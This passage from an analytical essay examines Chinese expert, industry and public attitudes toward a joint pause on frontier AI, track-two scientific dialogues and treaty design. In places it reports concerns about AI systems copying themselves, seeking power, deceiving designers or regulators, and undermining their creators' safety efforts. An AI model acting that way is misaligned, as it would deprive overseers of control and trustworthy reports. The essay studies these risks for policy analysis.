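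The phrase "Chinese Leaders" in the headline overstates the speakers' authority. Gao advises the government, but none of the three can commit it to anything. Faisal and Kanchwala both relied on the South China Morning Post's reporting. Xinhua, the state news agency, did not use the forum to announce a national refusal to slow down. Its report that night left out the argument about slowing down and quoted speakers on trust between universities and Hong Kong's role as a meeting place.

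The panel was responding to a proposal by American executives, and its members argued that China should not hold back its industry without good reason. This is good evidence that much of China's AI establishment would advise the government not to follow an American example, but weaker evidence of what they would say about a treaty that bound both countries.

### Scientists who have warned about AI

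Other Chinese scientists have supported a pause. Several in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023, and the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* gives their reasons. One said he did not agree with everything in the letter but hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on large language models. Another thought people had only "a couple of years" left, not decades, before AI outgrew their expectations. The signatories also included the founder of a small technology company and an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, who was partly worried about students' coursework.

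Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed that letter and the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, MIRI reports. He later told the UN Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks (MIRI quotes both men).

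Some of the Chinese scientists most vocal on AI safety work at leading institutions. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo among them. It describes Huang and Zhou as the heads of the state-backed laboratories central to AI research in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang as a professor at Tsinghua.

But warning about AI is different from asking for a pause. In a panel discussion translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, one speaker said that 95% of nuclear power research money goes to safety and asked whether the share for AI should be 10% or 15%, since AI too might lead to human extinction. A company could take that advice and keep training models as fast as before. Zeng went further by signing the 2023 letter, which asked developers to pause.

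There is little survey evidence on how common these views are. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We can learn what Chinese researchers think from this result only if enough of them took part and the results are broken down by country. The closest Chinese equivalent is an April 2023 survey, discussed below with the other polls, in which people working in AI were one group among several.

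### Fudan University's reading of a joint proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that depended on leading laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions. This was closer to a joint offer than most Western proposals. Two weeks later, five researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance responded with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which correctly describes the proposal as conditional and adds that it would need both the United States and China.

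The researchers doubted that anyone could check compliance with a treaty. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. They noted that in May the Pentagon had arranged for eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, which makes American work harder to observe. They also thought that several generations of models would appear before negotiators finished a treaty.

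Their argument that AI is too dispersed to control is weaker. They point to thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups, but few of those can afford to train a frontier model. A pause above a high threshold of computing power would not apply to most of them.

The Fudan researchers were also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published the proposal, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It released two new models five days after the proposal. Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter. The researchers also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They thought this made the company's call for a pause less persuasive.

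Karpf and Sacks made some of the same complaints about Anthropic's commercial interests, so those complaints don't tell us much about a distinctively Chinese view. Anthropic's work for the National Security Agency is different, because a Chinese reader has good reason to ask whether a company that helps American spies break into foreign networks would really have paused AI development when it said it had.

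The researchers do not argue that China should refuse a pause. They write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", so their doubt about participation applies to every government, including Washington. Their doubts about verification would also be easier to address than Gao's view that development must never stop, because better inspection tools could reassure someone who thinks the other side would cheat but would not persuade someone who opposes stopping at all.

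### The claim that China had no AI safety community

In 2023 some people who followed Chinese AI thought that those hoping for Chinese support for a pause were reading official statements too optimistically. One commentator in China, writing on an English-language forum that April, argued that the country had no real AI safety field. According to the commentator, the only significant organisation was Anyuan (Concordia in English), which worked on recruiting and educating people. Only one group did technical alignment research, and its founder funded it himself. Engineers who heard about the danger found it interesting and said they might move into safety work if it paid well, but they carried on with their existing jobs.

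Others disputed this even then. One Chinese writer reported that a magazine interview about AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat, China's main messaging service. But the description of the technical field was plausible, and a few signatures were weak evidence of a movement.

In 2025 leading Chinese researchers helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called this a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a framework for frontier risks with "yellow lines", which serve as warnings, and "red lines", which developers should not cross. The framework draws on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of one against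 the other. Applied strictly, the law would require a developer whose safety work had fallen behind to pace its development by holding back capability until safety caught up.

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that China has a real community concerned with frontier AI risk, but that it has much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The security agencies care most about the Party's control of information and social order, and the industrial ministries want people to adopt AI quickly. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing a model from escaping its developers' control or preventing fake videos of Party leaders.

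A Western negotiator would now find Chinese experts who understand the case for a pause and could help write its terms. It is much less certain that the experts could persuade ministries with other priorities.

### What the companies say about advanced AI

The evidence has weakened for the view, held for years by some Western specialists, that Chinese companies were not seriously trying to build AGI. If that view were right, the companies would give up little by pausing. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other companies have talked about self-improving AI in calls with investors. He considers himself an outlier in how seriously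 he takes this.

jacquesthibs reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improvement. By September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies had published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that sets out five stages towards AI that can improve without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

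At least one of these companies' founders also sees the danger. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that would create new risks for human oversight. His position resembles that of American executives who warn about the technology while building it, but it doesn't show whether he would stop if they did.

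Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to arrive gradually, through robots and experience of the physical world, whereas Americans imagine a sudden intelligence explosion in software. Qian suggests that each country's view reflects its resources, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to want an emergency halt. The difference could also make a treaty harder to write, because a ban on large training runs might seem misdirected to the Chinese side.

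jacquesthibs offers another explanation for the companies' relative calm: they have come to believe in AGI, but not in superintelligence far beyond it. On that view AI is a very valuable product and a manageable one. A company that thinks this way would object to a joint pause as well as a unilateral one, because it would be giving up the product to avoid a danger that it does not expect. But this is one observer's impression, and jacquesthibs thinks that opinion could shift quickly.

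Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers in safety too, expecting American companies to solve alignment and security and planning to borrow the solutions. A company with this plan has little reason to slow down for safety or to fund much safety research of its own.

### A DeepSeek engineer on slowing down

Chinese executives have said less in public about slowing AI development than about AI self-improvement. In 2023 the founder of the internet security company Qihoo 360 dismissed calls for a pause, according to the South China Morning Post.

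On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote a blog post that went viral. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's heaviest arithmetic on a chip, and expects AI to match that work within a year. In a passage translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu wrote that slacking off or sabotaging the training would be useless because other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end Liu's career anyway, leaving "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

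Liu dislikes the race but takes part because everyone else does, much as Schelling's hockey player went without a helmet because the other players did. Liu's participation is therefore weak evidence about whether Liu would welcome a rule that stopped everyone.

Liu's other remarks make it doubtful that Liu would welcome a pause on American terms. Liu fears losing skilled work and living in a society where a few companies own the best AI, rather than AI escaping human control. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share frontier AI cheaply and openly, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. A pause that kept Anthropic in the lead would come close to the future Liu is working to prevent. Liu and people who think similarly might support a pause if it also settled who could use the existing models.

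This is one engineer's post, though its popularity suggests that the feeling is common.

### What the companies have promised

Chinese companies have made few promises about safety, but Zhipu has promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below levels it considers intolerable. It made this promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also require each signatory to define those levels.

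On paper, Zhipu has promised to halt a dangerous model whatever its competitors do, which is a threshold of 0 in Granovetter's terms. But the commitments are voluntary and unenforced, Zhipu sets its own risk levels, and it is now pursuing a model that trains itself. The same is true of the American signatories, so these weaknesses are not specific to Chinese companies.

Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Unpublished tests may make the models safer, but they give a foreign government no evidence that DeepSeek would notice a dangerous capability or act on it.

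Lee thinks that Chinese developers worry less about catastrophe than about losing their business for breaking rules on politically sensitive content. This suggests that companies pay attention to what the state punishes, so their opinions about superintelligence would matter much less if Beijing decided to enforce a pause.

### What surveys of the public show

Western journalists often describe the Chinese public as untroubled by AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that many in China find the doomsday warnings remote and Western. She suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Chinese policymakers likewise tend to see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human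 control* (2026).

Polls broadly suggest that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua doesn't name the pollster or describe the sample, and its explanations for the optimism, such as stronger legal safeguards, flatter the government.

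Two older surveys had more useful questions. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), published by the centre that Zeng Yi directs, is based on an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people from most Chinese provinces had completed by 4 April 2023, within two weeks of the letter. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China.

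| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Voices from China*, 2023 | Response to the call for a pause | 27.39% for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4; 5.65% for six months without any research on large models |
| *Voices from China*, 2023 | Should an ethics, safety and governance framework be mandatory for every large model used in social services? | 90.81% yes |
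| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% yes; 7.5% took the opposite view |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Is cooperation between the US and China necessary for safe AI? | 61% yes |
| Survey cited by Xinhua, 2026 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% yes |

Most of the students who expected AI to do good must also have wanted the government to regulate it, because both groups were large majorities. Optimism about AI therefore does not imply opposition to limits on it. A person can enjoy a chatbot, expect AI to improve hospitals, and still want both countries to stop before building something uncontrollable. None of the optimism questions covered whether people wanted such a stop.

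About a third of Chinese respondents chose one of the two kinds of pause, if nobody could choose both. Americans seemed keener. In a YouGov poll at around the same time, 58% to 61% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% opposed it. A second American poll, with softer wording, found 51% in favour and 25% against. The Chinese students were also less favourable than the Americans when Corvino and Li asked them a similar question.

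The American and Chinese results are only roughly comparable, so the gap between 58 and 27 can't be treated as a national difference. American pollsters told people that technology leaders had signed the letter, and support fell when one pollster replaced "more than 1,000" leaders with "some". The Chinese questionnaire offered different kinds of pause as separate answers.

The answers may also overstate Chinese support for a pause now that Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. In April 2023 the American company OpenAI was the only one known to have trained a system as powerful as GPT-4, so a ban on anything stronger would have stopped it and let Chinese companies catch up. Some Chinese respondents may have supported the pause because China would have given up nothing. On the other hand, respondents had not yet seen AI agents break into companies, and seeing this might have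 made them more cautious.

The 566 respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire about AI, and 92% already knew about large models. Farmers and older people are probably almost absent. A random sample of this size would give a margin of error of about four points on the 27%, but that margin doesn't apply to a self-selected group. The students are even less typical of the public, though some of them will run Chinese companies and ministries, so their opinions may be a better guide to future policy than a national poll.

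Political caution could bias the answers in either direction. Someone who knows that the government wants AI development may hesitate to support stopping it, but may also agree too readily that the government should regulate it. In that blog post, Liu cut short a sentence about communism, explaining that the rest might not get past the censors. Anonymity helps, and the students must have been at least somewhat candid, because they named surveillance as their greatest worry about AI.

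The students also ranked AI last in a list of possible threats to humanity's existence. This is the strongest sign in these surveys that a pause would lack popular support in China, because people seldom want to give up much to avoid a danger they rank below others. But the students answered in 2024, two years before the incidents that alarmed Amodei, and neither survey included a question about whether China should pause if the United States did.

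## Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Neither survey included a question about a pause that the United States would join. Some Chinese scientists have come closer to addressing that question in meetings with Western colleagues, where participants had to agree on limits for both countries and then sign them.

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In track-one talks, governments negotiate. In track-two talks, academics, former officials and other people who cannot commit a state meet informally. In track-1.5 talks, serving officials join them in a private capacity. A joint pause is one of the ideas that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes track two as a way to explore such ideas.

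### How a dialogue works

The main series of talks between Chinese and Western scientists on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started it in 2023. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the meetings with different partners each time. Its partners for the Shanghai meeting included the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

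Participants discuss the risks for a day or more, write a short statement that they sign as individuals, and then take it to people with more power. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an organiser's account. Organisers like to report enthusiasm, and officials can be polite to famous guests without committing to anything.

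The English and Chinese versions of a statement can differ. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives both versions of the first statement, and the Chinese is firmer. In English, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and developers "should" show regulators that their most advanced systems will not cross certain red lines. In Chinese, AI "will" pose that risk, and developers "must" prove their case to win the regulators' approval. In the Chinese translation of the 2026 statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" became hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Treaty negotiators would argue over such differences, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on a single word in either language.

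Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that experts in these talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. This risk makes a pause harder to discuss, because working out how to check another country's training runs means talking about how each side trains its models.

### The five meetings

IDAIS's own website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories of the first four statements. The second column shows how many of them worked in mainland China.

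| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Strongest limit proposed | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Shut down any system that crosses a red line, with all its copies | Independent audits; governments monitor large data centres |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 24 | Five red lines, including no self-improvement without human approval | Registration of large training runs; international audits of national rules |
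| Venice, September 2024 | 11 of 31 | States could require experts' approval before further training | Research on ways for states to check one another |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Global red lines for what AI systems may do | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang among them | Delay the release of models above a threshold of cyber capability | Leading AI countries test models themselves |

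None of the five groups proposed a general pause. But several of their proposals would stop particular projects.

The Chinese signatories at Ditchley were Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Zeng had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter that spring. Besides the shutdown rule, the group wanted developers to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Russell said that if developers could not show that their approach was safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

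The Beijing meeting brought in people closer to power and to the industry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed, and so did Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who later moderated the Hong Kong panel. Company signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out five things that no AI system should do:

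- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of these lines

The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. To enforce the limits, countries would deny market access to others whose rules failed an international audit. Most calls for a pause include no such penalty for non-participants. However, the group did not specify how large a training run would have to be before a developer had to register it, so a negotiator could not have used the text as a draft.

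Participants at the Venice meeting came closest to proposing a conditional pause. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts accepted it. This rule would halt individual developers, one at a time, in any country that adopted it. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. They also asked governments to fund research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the statement.

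By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the participants were describing some dangers as present. They said that some existing systems could undermine their creators' safety efforts and showed a tendency to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety group whose chief executive took part. Two of the signatories worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that the industry ministry oversees. They were probably the closest thing to state representatives on any of the lists.

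The London meeting began ten days after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, and the participants focused on criminals and terrorists. Their statement is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They expected that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities previously limited to states. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delay before release, and to write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises.

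Delaying a release does not stop development, because a company could train the next model while it waited. In this respect the London text is weaker than the Venice one. But the London text names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility and concerns people both governments regard as enemies, so officials might find it easier to adopt.

The IDAIS London Declaration also makes a point that goes against a Chinese commercial interest. Its signatories wrote that delays matter especially for open-weight models, because nobody can take back a release. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed. Their agreement about open-weight models is better evidence of conviction than their agreement that catastrophes are bad.

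### Other channels

As of May 2024, Concordia AI knew of eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, according to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Only two of them were mainly about frontier safety. By comparison, over 40 dialogues on all subjects were running between China and the United States alone. Foreign policy and military specialists dominated the AI dialogues, and few scientists or people from industry took part. The number of AI dialogues has since grown, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report, but experts on the two sides had hardly begun to discuss frontier AI in the years when the China objection took hold.

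The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and security since 2019. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had joined closed-door talks with Chinese experts in Geneva. That March, a news story carried by Today in the Markets also mentioned closed-door meetings between Chinese experts and leading AI companies in the preceding months.

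In July 2025, alongside the Shanghai AI conference, Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. It was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly, but it also prevents American sceptics from learning which Chinese participants made which concessions.

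Chinese and Western experts agree most easily on what to research. People from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Huawei and Ant Group contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose topics include how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Huawei's participation is notable because American policy has targeted the company so heavily. However, the document is a list of research topics and includes no call to stop any work.

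### What a signature is worth

The statements show that a good number of senior Chinese scientists, and a few company leaders, accept that some AI systems should not exist and that outsiders should check compliance. The claim that no serious person in China would consider shared limits is therefore wrong.

The Chinese experts' signatures are weak evidence about what their government would do, because the experts would probably have signed anyway. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of Beijing joining a pause is 5%. Suppose also that Chinese experts would sign something like the Venice text 90% of the time if Beijing would join, and 70% of the time if it would not. Their signatures then raise the chance to about 6%. Now suppose that serving officials had signed instead, and that they would do so 50% of the time if Beijing would join but only 10% of the time if it would not.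 The chance would then rise to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results is the main reason to discount track two talks.

The way participants are chosen makes the problem worse. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide meant to help organisers of such events reduce large-scale risks from AI. Fynn Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum. Someone with that aim has good reason to invite people who already take the risks seriously. They have much less reason to invite Gao Wen, who said in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though a meeting designed to measure Chinese opinion would need him. The first four lists of signatories include nobody from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, or from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

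The signatories have also given up little by signing so far. Zhang Peng accepted the red line against AI that improves itself without human approval, and his company now reportedly wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He could answer that a human will approve each step, and Anthropic could say the same of Claude, which writes most of Anthropic's code. Both companies can come this close to the red line without admitting to a breach, so it does not restrain them much.

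In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

People may also attend talks for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the official talks as a way to see where China was going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can reason the same way about track two talks.

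### The Pugwash precedent

Organisers of these talks often look back to the Cold War, as the signatories in Beijing did. The best-known example from that period is the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Americans and Soviets attended, as did a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. Western sceptics raised complaints similar to those made about today's talks. The Soviet delegates came with their government's approval, and investigators for the US Senate treated the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda.

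Even so, some of the scientists' ideas reached negotiators. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to record the tremors from underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

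American scientists also argued at Pugwash from 1964 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet leaders rejected this for several years, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting such defences. The scientists deserve some of the credit, though both governments also wanted to avoid the expense.

Pugwash had these results partly because some participants soon held office. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser within weeks. The scientists could also propose a specific device, the seismic station, for detecting hidden tests. The Venice signatories asked for research into an equivalent for AI but had no device to propose.

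IDAIS has good connections on the Chinese side. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, as MIRI notes. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. IDAIS's connections on the American side have been much weaker. All five meetings took place outside the United States, and the organisers' accounts mention no session with serving American officials, although there may have been private briefings. Pugwash needed both governments to listen, but so far the AI scientists have mostly reached the Chinese government, whose participation Americans doubt.

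### Cases where an idea may have reached policy

ITU says that track-two statements informed later official negotiations. The strongest candidate for such influence is the November 2024 agreement in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, since the Brookings and Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI for five years by then. But the United States, Britain and France had already adopted the same rule, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China to match it. The expert talks may have helped, though ordinary diplomacy could also explain the agreement by itself.

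The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 also followed expert discussions. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and the Shanghai workshop had dealt with crisis coordination. As Xi arrived in Washington, two researchers at the Tsinghua security centre described what such a channel would need. Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to name responsible departments and clarify which incidents require notification, and Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact (China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). The announcement came within days. The experts may have influenced it, but it left out the details they thought essential.

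The influence of the talks is easier to trace inside China. In Venice, Yao, Xue and Zeng called on states to fund and staff AI safety institutes properly, and five months later they were among the leaders of China's new equivalent, an association. At its session in Shanghai in 2025, an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the association's founders had the government's support. However, Britain and the United States had set up institutes in 2023, so Beijing also had those examples to copy.

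The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for frontier risks is a closer match to the Beijing red lines, and includes four of the five in some form. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The framework sets red lines and warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI, and deception. The laboratory tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing these lines, so a state-backed institution turned an agreed idea into a working test. The idea did not become law. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests this is because the Chinese authorities concentrate on controlling content, which makes proposals about losing control of AI unlikely to get much support.

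Similar wording is poor evidence that the talks influenced Chinese officials. Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, three months after the Ditchley meeting, but Chinese officials had long used the phrase for limits such as the minimum area of farmland. And in July 2023, before IDAIS existed, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

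There is even less evidence that the talks influenced American policy. President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government the day before the Ditchley group's statement recommended registering the most capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 the Trump administration held back powerful models, much as the London signatories had proposed in April, but both were responding to Mythos, which is enough to explain the similarity.

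### Why the talks rarely changed the Western argument

One possible reason is that American officials did not know about the talks. The meetings were small and often private, and few newspapers covered them. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, placed the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park, even though the institute that publishes Noema co-hosted the Venice meeting. It is not known how many American officials had heard of the series.

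But people who knew of such talks often discounted them. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, said in a Brookings discussion that he had heard scepticism about track-two dialogues both inside government and after leaving it. Anthropic met Chinese experts in 2023, according to the Financial Times, and one of its researchers, Sam Bowman, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nonetheless called the chances of a global pause "very low". His view is reasonable even for someone who has read the statements, since nobody at these meetings could speak for a government.

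Specialists who favour engagement draw the same distinction. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said that "it matters to have that kind of green light from the top in China", even if the official dialogue starts small. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The scientists' efforts have narrowed the difference in how experts see the risks, but have not done much to narrow it between the governments.

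The statements called for compulsory registration, independent audits, international inspection of national rules, and spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. Prominent Chinese scientists' support for these measures was also inconvenient for politicians in Washington who opposed them at home, largely regardless of their views on China.

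## Pauses that depend on China joining

The main constructive reply to the objection that China would not join is a conditional pause, in which the United States stops only when China does, so neither country has to stop first.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal and Amodei's December post both made a pause depend on China joining. Both also required that the parties be able to verify the pause, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) and Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

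### How treaties write the condition

Governments often make promises that depend on what other governments do. A state signs a treaty and later ratifies it, usually after its legislature agrees. The treaty binds nobody until it has the ratifications its entry-into-force clause requires.

Some of these clauses require only a set number of ratifications, regardless of which states ratify. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons needed 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. A pause on AI that took effect after 50 ratifications could fail in the same way if none of its members were able to train a frontier model, even if they all complied.

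Other clauses name the states that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. Negotiators listed countries that had nuclear reactors or other advanced nuclear technology, so that no country likely to make nuclear weapons could keep testing after its rivals had stopped.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Although 179 states have ratified it, nine of the 44 have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Any one of the nine can keep it from entering into force. India objected to the clause during the negotiations, so naming a state can also make it less willing to join.

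The more countries that must ratify a treaty, the less likely it is to take effect. If each of 44 states had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 41%. With two states it is 96%. A pause on frontier AI could start with very few countries, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years, even without enforcement elsewhere.

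The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, often cited as a warning about holdouts, cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including both China and the United States. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. If a pause in AI development required both countries to join before it took effect, the United States could block it just as China could.

The veto also affects safety in the United States, because everyone may keep building until the last country ratifies. That is reasonable if the main danger is a Chinese lead. But if the main danger is an accident in an American company's own systems, making every precaution depend on China's agreement gives Beijing control over American safety. Amodei avoids this by attaching the condition only to a pause, and not to Anthropic's own precautions.

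A treaty can have some effect before it takes force. The signatories of the test ban set up a commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system in advance, and by 2018 it had 278 staff and a budget of $128 million. Between 1999 and 2023, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty was only part of the reason, because other things also discouraged testing, including computer simulation and the political consequences. The United States and China could likewise build and try out checks on AI before either had agreed to a pause.

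### Conditions that start small

Countries can begin with whoever is willing, or with whatever terms both sides will accept, and widen the agreement later instead of waiting for a complete one.

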